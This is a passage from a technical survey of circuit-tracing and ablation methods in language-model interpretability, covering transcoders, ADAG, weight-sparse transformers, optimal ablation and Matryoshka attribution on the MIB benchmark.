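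They then ran a more demanding test, which the Llama study lacks. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the model could easily stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the inserted state. For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

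### What the error nodes leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a request for malicious software used scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

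Graphs made of neurons have no error nodes, because neurons are part of the original model. They also require no training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. Both kinds of graph treat attention patterns as fixed, so neither explains how those patterns form. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the transcoder graph traced the answer "B" to features for the letter, but did not show how the model identified B as the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

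### Three checks on the transcoder graphs

Ameisen and colleagues do not use the neuron studies' faithfulness and completeness ratios. Their closest equivalent to faithfulness is a test that replaces every MLP with the transcoder, leaves out the error nodes, and lets attention run normally. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score. It measures all the active features together, far more than appear in any circuit diagram. Restoring the error nodes for a given prompt makes the outputs match exactly on that prompt by construction, so that match is not evidence of faithfulness.

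The second check measures how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. The completeness score gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to the most important nodes. In this third sense of "completeness", a high score is good and no ablation is needed. In an example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders at each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement score shows much more clearly how often unexplained steps interrupt paths.

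The scores fall when researchers simplify a graph for display. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the small diagrams in their case studies are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out necessary parts that the researchers considered uninteresting.

For the third check, they intervened on features and compared the results with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. They also disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short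 steps than for long chains of steps.

Arora and colleagues complain that the transcoder work lacks a comparison in which neurons replace the features. Ameisen and colleagues did compare their transcoder graphs with neuron graphs, and the transcoders did better on every measure. But they first set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero, which discards part of what the MLPs compute. Their result does not show whether transcoders would beat neuron graphs that keep every activation.

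### ADAG: grouping neurons automatically

In April 2026, the four researchers behind the Llama circuit published *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for automating the manual steps. They say that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people to interpret the parts. This slightly overstates the case, because *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* had already described a largely automatic way to group features by their responses to varied prompts. On two circuits for state capitals, its groups averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, as those terms are defined for transcoders.

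ADAG gives each neuron two profiles for each prompt. The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits. ADAG computes both as activation times gradient, using RelP's backward pass. It uses profiles because a neuron may respond to a token far back in the text or affect an output much further on, so the passages on which the neuron is most active can be a poor guide to what it responds to or affects.

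The method then measures how similar two neurons are:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of their input profiles and, separately, of their output profiles.
2. Set any negative similarity to zero.
3. Take the harmonic mean of the two numbers.
4. Average the result over all the prompts in which both neurons appear.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. Spectral clustering, a standard method, then groups the neurons by their pairwise similarities. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, and used 64 for the 50 capitals questions.

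| Clustering method, 64 groups | Unevenness of group sizes (lower is better) | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, other steps similar | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| K-means on the combined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group are much closer to each other than to other groups. ADAG's groups score 0.19, so they are not sharply separated. One variant that Arora and colleagues tested scored 0.27, but its groups were far more uneven in size and 5.2% of its pairs had opposite effects.

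One language model proposes descriptions of a group based on its average profile. Another model then predicts the profile from only a proposed description and the prompts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For input profiles, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. For output profiles, the language model scored higher, at 0.812 against 0.648.

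The comparison favours the language model because it had up to 20 attempts per group, and the best attempt was selected using the same score as the comparison itself. A description that helps another language model make numerical predictions may also not be the most useful one for a person. The expert did much better on the inputs to "say Austin", scoring 0.665 against the language model's 0.437.

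Finally, Arora and colleagues set each group's activations to zero and recorded the answers. Of the 25 groups in their results for the Dallas question, only "capital city first token" changed the top answer.

| Group set to zero | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
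| Capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

The other 21 groups left "Austin" between 94.1% and 96.9%. Many of them have labels about other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo", and seem to play little part in this question.

Removing the "Dallas Texas" group clearly damages the model's knowledge of which state is involved, but "Austin" is still the most likely answer. Enough of that knowledge must reach the output by other routes, so the group does not fully account for the first reasoning step. The "Los Angeles California" group accounts for even less on a question whose answer is "Sacramento". Zeroing it left the right answer with a probability of 89.1%, only a few points lower than when groups with little effect were zeroed.

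The model seems to get a question about Georgia wrong by default, since most ablations left "Georgia" well ahead of "Atlanta". Zeroing a group called "state name bias" put "Atlanta" first, at 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". The same ablation lowered "Texas" from about 1.5% to 0.5% on the Dallas question, which also fits the group's name.

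## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits that may mislead

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to read partly because every neuron is connected to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with few connections. They then extracted a small circuit for each of 20 tasks, and one circuit has only nine connections. A replication three months later found that their extraction method can produce circuits that work differently from the model they come from.

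### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 would keep 0.9 and −0.4. The optimiser still computes gradients for the weights at zero, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. They started with every weight in use and usually lowered the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

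A neuron in a weight-sparse transformer can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the frontier.

### Learning which nodes to keep

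Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit's nodes include MLP neurons, single coordinates of queries, keys and values, and single coordinates of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to one coordinate therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

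Instead of scoring the nodes, Gao and colleagues learned a mask, which is a keep-or-remove decision for every node. Each node i has a parameter τ_i, and

value of node i = its own activation if τ_i > 0, otherwise its mean over the training data.

The jump between keeping and removing has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth sigmoid instead. The model's weights stay fixed while the mask parameters change to minimise

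task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c sets the price of a node. The same mask applies to all prompts and token positions. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They report the circuit's size as its number of edges.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) had already learned masks for the edges of ordinary models in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, and Matryoshka attribution later learned a whole ranking in a similar way. In the sparse models, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores. Their smaller size does not make these circuits more faithful, because the masks are trained to reach low loss with few nodes.

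### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One sets a residual coordinate that is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and the other sets a coordinate that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first coordinate as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the sign of the value, which determines the closing mark.

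The head's query seemed to be constant, so Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value and ran the model on its whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the full model, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

Another circuit, which closes nested lists, predicted mistakes in the full model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. If the signal is 1 at a bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 50 average only 0.04. As this dilution suggests, the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list as if it were nested.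 This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted how the unpruned model would behave on unusual inputs.

### Smaller circuits and how the authors checked them

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss.

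They also ran the reverse test. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. This is the completeness test without converting the result to a ratio. It shows that the model's performance depends on the selected nodes, but a node can matter to the full model for a different reason than it does to the circuit.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with one it takes on a random input, and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. They still argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That assumption is doubtful when an optimiser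 selects the nodes to ablate, because it can search for the rare combinations that help.

### The replication

In February 2026, Drori published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* on the forum LessWrong. He trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks:

- In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
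- A simplified version of indirect object identification uses sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer, "her", matches the first name.
- In the question task, the model ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the question task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

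Drori made one important change, replacing removed nodes with zero instead of their means, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. He later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. A commenter, apparently one of the original researchers, was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits and said that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite".

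### Four signs of unfaithfulness

Drori first replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed only a third as many nodes for a similar loss, which is mildly reassuring. But the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so finding a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

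The circuit for the real pronoun task had a different problem. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit kept this head but removed all its queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name, although the head does locate it in the full model. Mean ablation could produce the same error, since giving every position the same key also makes attention uniform.

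Some nodes also changed their behaviour after pruning:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 | at the last token, shows the gender of the first name | at the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | does not distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

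Anyone who labelled these nodes from their activations in the circuit would misidentify their roles in the model. The commenter who questioned the ablation result called this demonstration "very crisp".

The last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. During pruning for indirect object identification, the two names in each sentence always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the right rule, or the one that does not match the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it was not using the wrong rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability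 close to zero on same-gender sentences.

These results do not show that the circuit for closing strings is wrong. Gao and colleagues used larger models and a different ablation, and checked their descriptions of the circuit's nodes with manual patching. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that distinction. It tests single weights in models from both studies and finds that far more of them are interpretable than in a dense model.

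### How a mask can find the wrong circuit

Removing a node can help a circuit if the node would have cancelled the circuit's output. Suppose node p is +1 for male names and −1 for female names, node q is the opposite, and p + q is the model's preference for "is" over "when". The full model has no preference, because p and q cancel. A mask that keeps p and removes q solves the nonsense task perfectly. Mean ablation does not prevent this, because q's mean is zero if the names are balanced.

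The reverse test, removing p from the full model, also fails to expose the problem. It leaves q, which always ranks the wrong answer higher, so p appears necessary as well as sufficient. Comparing the circuit with the full model reveals the problem, because the full model cannot do the task.

Even that comparison fails if the model also has a third node, r, with the same values as p. The full model now does the task. The circuit {p} matches it exactly, for a faithfulness of 1, and removing p leaves q + r = 0, for a completeness of 0. But {r} has the same perfect scores, so the scores cannot identify either as the true circuit. Both circuits also leave out q, which affects the output on every input.

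Layer normalisation provides another way for a mask to reach a low loss. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and its component in the direction of the right answer is 5. Dividing by the length gives 0.5. If pruning cuts that component to 0.5 but also shrinks the whole stream to length 1, the result is still 0.5, whereas dividing by the original 10 would give 0.05. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisors improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but made it worse in another, so normalisation does not explain the whole problem.

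Siyu Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied some of these lessons to a similar mask method for image classifiers. The mask has to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and normalisation cannot amplify the remaining activations beyond their scale in the full model. Zhang also compares circuits only when they match their models equally well. Under these rules, circuits in the dense model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and circuits in four models with 70% or 90% of their weights removed were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. But those weights were removed after ordinary training, so the result does not show whether training a language model to be sparse gives it smaller faithful circuits.

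Another remedy, proposed by a second commenter on Drori's post, is adversarial ablation. The experimenter chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser then chooses which of the others to ablate in order to maximise the loss. In the example with p, q and r, the optimiser would ablate r and leave q running. The circuit {p} would then fail, because it works only when q is absent. The optimiser needs limits, such as having to use one choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could make a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use adversarial ablation to split a small model's weights into simpler parts, and say it seemed important for identifying which parts affect the output.

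Cross-layer transcoders, which are also learned, can have the same weakness as masks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace the circuit's chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

The disagreement over zero and mean ablation has a longer history. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues retested it in 2024, they found that changing the test procedure could push the score above 100% or below 0%.

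| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| Use values from a counterfactual prompt instead of means | lower |
| Ablate removed heads at every position and keep the others at every position | lower |
| Compute the means over more prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | much higher |

The original circuit specifies the token positions at which each head matters, and ignoring those positions lowered the score.

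Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. A node test keeps all the connections between the retained nodes, including those that the circuit leaves out. An edge test removes these connections too. It scores higher even though it removes more, which suggests that some of the extra connections make the right answer less likely.

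The score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's, because this ratio varies between prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing them gives a score of 100%. But dividing first gives scores of 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On some real prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit matched the model much better on average than on many individual prompts.

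Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuit should be clear. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one but searched with counterfactual ablation, and their three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

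The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Gao and colleagues took their means over all the training data, not just a task's prompts. Ablating to these means removes much of what the task's prompts have in common, so the circuits have to supply more of it.

Newer work finds the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual ablation to build circuits for completing Python documentation. When it retested them with mean ablation, accuracy was 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that attention heads with importance scores near zero sometimes had high faithfulness when all other heads were set to zero. Removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit, so faithfulness alone would have been misleading.

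### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to find a less arbitrary replacement value. They distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but the replacement value can also mislead later layers, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a component A with the constant that does the least damage:

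a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(M(x), M(x with A set to a)).

Here M(x) is the model's output on input x, and D measures how far the ablated output is from it. Zero ablation, mean ablation and values from a random other prompt all use replacements that do not depend on x. The average damage from each method is therefore the damage from one constant, or an average over several constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that must come from spoofing, because the best constant also contains no information about x.

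The excess was large for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as random values and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the replacement value.

The choice of ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found with as many edges as the original hand-made one had only 29% less error. Under the other kinds of ablation, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made one had 84% to 85% less error, which made the hand-made circuit look far from optimal.

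Li and Janson learn the constants together with the mask when they search for circuits. Their target is the full model's output, so the search would not reward a circuit for doing a nonsense task that the model cannot do. It could still select a circuit that follows the wrong rule, as Drori's did, if that rule gives the same outputs as the model's own rule on every prompt used in the search.

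## Matryoshka attribution: learning the ranking instead of computing it

A learned mask gives a circuit of only one size, so getting a smaller or larger circuit requires training another mask. Matryoshka attribution, which a group at Stanford published in September 2026, learns a ranking of all components in a single run, so the top k components form a circuit for every k. It leads the public leaderboard of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, by a wide margin. Most of that margin comes from circuits that favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

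### The benchmark and its two scores

MIB's circuit track covers indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into easy and hard parts. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task (GPT-2 small gets 6% of the multiple-choice questions right), so the benchmark uses twelve model-task pairs.

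The main entries rank attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the edges between them. An MLP block with 14,336 neurons counts as one component, so a good score does not show that a method can find the right neurons.

Mueller and colleagues test each ranking at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, using counterfactual ablation. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model, the two summary scores are

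CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and 0 is best. A useless ranking, with a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half the model and 1 only for the whole model, would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the benchmark joins the last two points with a straight line. Random rankings of edges have similar CMDs, between 0.68 and 0.75.

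Mueller and colleagues intended CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for finding every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, likewise recommends CMD when the aim is to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour. Edin and colleagues object that CMD can penalise a method for correctly detecting a harmful component, because the method may give that component a large absolute score and add it to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness. The objection is reasonable for circuits that score below the full model, but it does not justify circuits that score above it.

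### Relevance patching on the benchmark

RelP only tied with attribution patching on the benchmark's edges in Llama 3.1. The table compares that result, which Arora and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, with the baselines from Mueller and colleagues, including rankings of whole components. Each CMD is averaged over that model's five tasks.

| Ranking | Average CMD in Llama 3.1 (lower is better) |
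|---|---|
| Edges, RelP | 0.08 |
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.08 |
| Edges, IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| Edges, IG-activations | 0.16 |
| Heads and MLPs, IG-inputs | 0.41 |
| Heads and MLPs, attribution patching | 0.45 |
| Edges, random | 0.74 |

The choice between edges and whole components matters much more than the choice of scoring method. The benchmark counts a head or MLP as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole components cannot be as selective as an edge circuit of the same size.

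Exact patching of every edge is not a reliable upper limit on performance. On indirect object identification, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where attribution patching did better, at 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they had only enough compute to run exact patching on a few examples, and because the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

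### One score per component and a random budget

Aryaman Arora, who led the study of neuron circuits in Llama, is also the first author of the new method. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one score for each component as follows:

1. Set the scores s of all N components to 0.
2. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, along with a pair of prompts.
3. Find the number c for which the values α_i = σ(s_i + c) add up to k, where σ is the sigmoid function. These values are the mask.
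4. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace each component's value with α_i × (its own value) + (1 − α_i) × (its value on the counterfactual prompt). Its own value here is whatever it computes from the earlier, already blended components.
5. Compute the logit difference, and use its gradient to change the scores so that the difference grows.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The final test replaces the soft mask with a hard one, which keeps the top k components and fully patches the rest.

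Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the budget is 1. Setting c = −1 gives mask values of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05, which add up to 1.05, slightly too much. Setting c = −1.2 gives 0.69, 0.23 and 0.04, which add up to 0.96, too little. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to c = −1.11 and a mask of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. If the second component has the value 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, the model runs with that component set to 0.25 × 4 = 1.

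With a budget of 2, c is 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. All three are higher than before, so a larger budget includes each component more fully and never removes one. The circuits nest inside one another like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

Because the budget fixes the size of the mask, researchers do not have to tune a penalty on the number of components. The mask is also smooth, so the method does not need the approximate gradients that hard masks require.

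### Why the first update is a gradient score

Let e_i be the gradient of the metric with respect to component i, times the difference between the component's own value and its counterfactual value. This is an attribution patching score, except that it comes from the partly patched model. Raising s_i raises α_i at the rate α_i(1 − α_i), but it also lowers c slightly, because the mask must still add up to k. Under plain gradient ascent with learning rate η, the two effects together give

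change in s_i = η × α_i(1 − α_i) × (e_i − ē),

where ē is the average of all the e's, weighted by α(1 − α). At the first step every mask value is k/N, so α(1 − α) is the same for all components and the update ranks them exactly as e does. For instance, with three components, a budget of 1 and gradient scores of 3, 1 and −1, every α is 1/3 and ē is 1. The changes are η × 2/9 × 2 = 0.44η, then 0, then −0.44η. A learning rate of 4.5 would produce the scores 2, 0 and −2 from the example above.

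The budget is random, so the expected first step is an average over masks from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Writing t for k/N, it is approximately

(η/6) × ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) × (e_i(t) − ē(t)) dt.

This is a form of integrated gradients along the path from the fully patched model to the intact one, minus the average over components. Standard IG weights all points on the path equally, while this version gives the middle a weight of 1.5 and the ends weights near 0. Arora and colleagues note that it resembles IG-inputs more than conductance, because the change in activation is not measured step by step along the path.

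The equivalence assumes plain gradient steps, but the main experiments use Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of that score's gradient. A small constant ε in the divisor limits this normalisation. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, the first step depends only on the gradient's sign, so the score of a component with a tiny effect moves as far as the score of one with a large effect. This hurt the method badly on neurons. Feucht and colleagues had already identified important layer-18 neurons for four arithmetic tasks in Llama. Matryoshka attribution ranked them no better than chance with ε = 10⁻⁸, but matched or beat IG with ε = 10⁻².

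After the first step, the mask becomes uneven and the method is no longer a version of IG. It now measures each gradient while low-ranked components are mostly patched, so a component scores highly if it is useful together with other high-ranked components.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem for conserving and linear attribution methods does not apply to their method, which is neither. Adding 5 to every score lowers c by 5 and leaves the mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores cannot represent the output. In a model with a single component, the budget alone determines the mask value, so the gradient is zero and the score stays at 0. If the method were linear, it would therefore have to give every component of an additive model a score of 0.

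Their more important argument is that Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the theorem, recommended optimising directly for the task, as this method does. That is a fair reading, but optimising directly helps only with the task in the loss. A ranking trained to keep a logit difference high is not designed to predict the effect of a small increase in one neuron, which is the kind of question the theorem covers.

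### Learned, gradient and intervention rankings compared

On the leaderboard's secret test set, the edge version of Matryoshka attribution averages a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranges from 45.9% to 343.0% across the pairings.

Arora and colleagues retested many older methods on heads and whole MLPs, using the public test set. The table shows each method's average CPR and number of passes through the model per task.

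| Ranking | Kind | CPR | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | learned | 2.06 | 500 |
| Node Pruning, masks of many sizes combined | learned | 1.85 | about 25,000 |
| Node Pruning, one mask | learned | 1.62 | 3,000 |
| AttnLRP | gradient | 1.32 | 100–1,000 |
| GIM | gradient | 1.31 | 100–1,000 |
| IG-inputs, ten steps | gradient | 1.29 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Exact patching of the original run | intervention | 1.14 | 63,000–144,000 |
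| IG-inputs, five steps | gradient | 0.82 | 500–5,000 |
| RelP | gradient | 0.73 | 100–1,000 |
| Attribution patching | gradient | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| Exact restoration in the counterfactual run | intervention | 0.28 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Random | none | 0.27 | 0 |

The two intervention methods use forward passes, and the others use backward passes, which take more compute. Even so, exact patching takes by far the most compute of any method here, and it ranks only in the middle of the table. Restoring single components is barely better than a random order, probably because most of these behaviours need several components at once, as in the min(a, b) example.

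The number of steps matters more for IG here than in the GPT-2 experiments by Hanna and colleagues, who settled on five. Increasing the steps from five to ten raised CPR by almost 0.5, but increasing them to thirty brought no further gain. Conductance and IG-inputs performed almost equally well, averaging 0.83 and 0.82 on the validation data. Frozen attention weights only partly explain RelP's low score. When Arora and colleagues let the gradient through those weights, the validation average rose from 0.72 to 0.85.

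The weaker gradient methods mostly ranked attention heads as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Llama has 1,024 heads and only 32 MLPs, so misranking a few large components may account for much of the gap.

Edges and individual neurons need 5,000 training steps instead of 500. Training for ten times as many steps raised the validation CPR for heads and MLPs from 2.06 to 2.30. Results vary between runs. On the hard science questions, the main run scored 2.99, while the average over three random seeds was 2.50. The same procedure can rank a model's weights instead of its activations by blending two versions of the model rather than two prompts.

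### What a CPR above 1 means

A circuit that matches the model at every size has a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences greatly exceed the model's. If the intact model has a logit difference of 3, and ablating everything lowers it to −3, a faithfulness of 5.6 corresponds to a logit difference of −3 + 5.6 × 6 = 30.6. The circuit then gives the right answer about 20 trillion times the probability of the wrong one, compared with about 20 times for the intact model.

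This counts as a failure under CMD. The average distance from 1 cannot be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so a CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6. The useless ranking described earlier, which recovers nothing until it includes most of the model, has a CMD of 0.75. If faithfulness above 1 earned no credit, no method could have a CPR above 1, so at least 2.65 of the 3.65 points between first and second place come from overshoot rather than better recovery of the model's behaviour.

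In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion by measurement. They evaluated the published Matryoshka circuits of heads and MLPs on all twelve pairings and summed 1 − CMD. The totals were 1.0 for Matryoshka and 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner, or average CMDs of 0.92 and 0.24. (An average CPR of 2.06 would imply a CMD of at least 1.06, so the published circuits or the scoring must differ slightly from those in the table.) But overshoot does not explain everything, because the Matryoshka circuits' average faithfulness also rose somewhat earlier than JuntaLearner's as the circuits grew.

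The overshoot follows from the training objective, which has no upper limit. The method can keep increasing the logit difference by patching components that hold the model's preference back, as a mask does when it removes a node that cancels another. Arora and colleagues also tried other objectives, on ten tasks with heads and MLPs:

| Training objective | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
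| Maximise the right answer's probability | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Match the model's output probabilities | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Minimise CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |

All four objectives had the same compactness, which measures how well small circuits preserve the model's answer, so the extra CPR did not come with better small circuits. The last two objectives aim to reproduce the model, which makes them better suited to explaining it, but they would lose on a leaderboard that ranks methods by CPR.

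### Compactness and individual neurons

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. Circuits with up to 1% of the components contribute less than 1% of the area, while those with more than half of the components contribute 50%.

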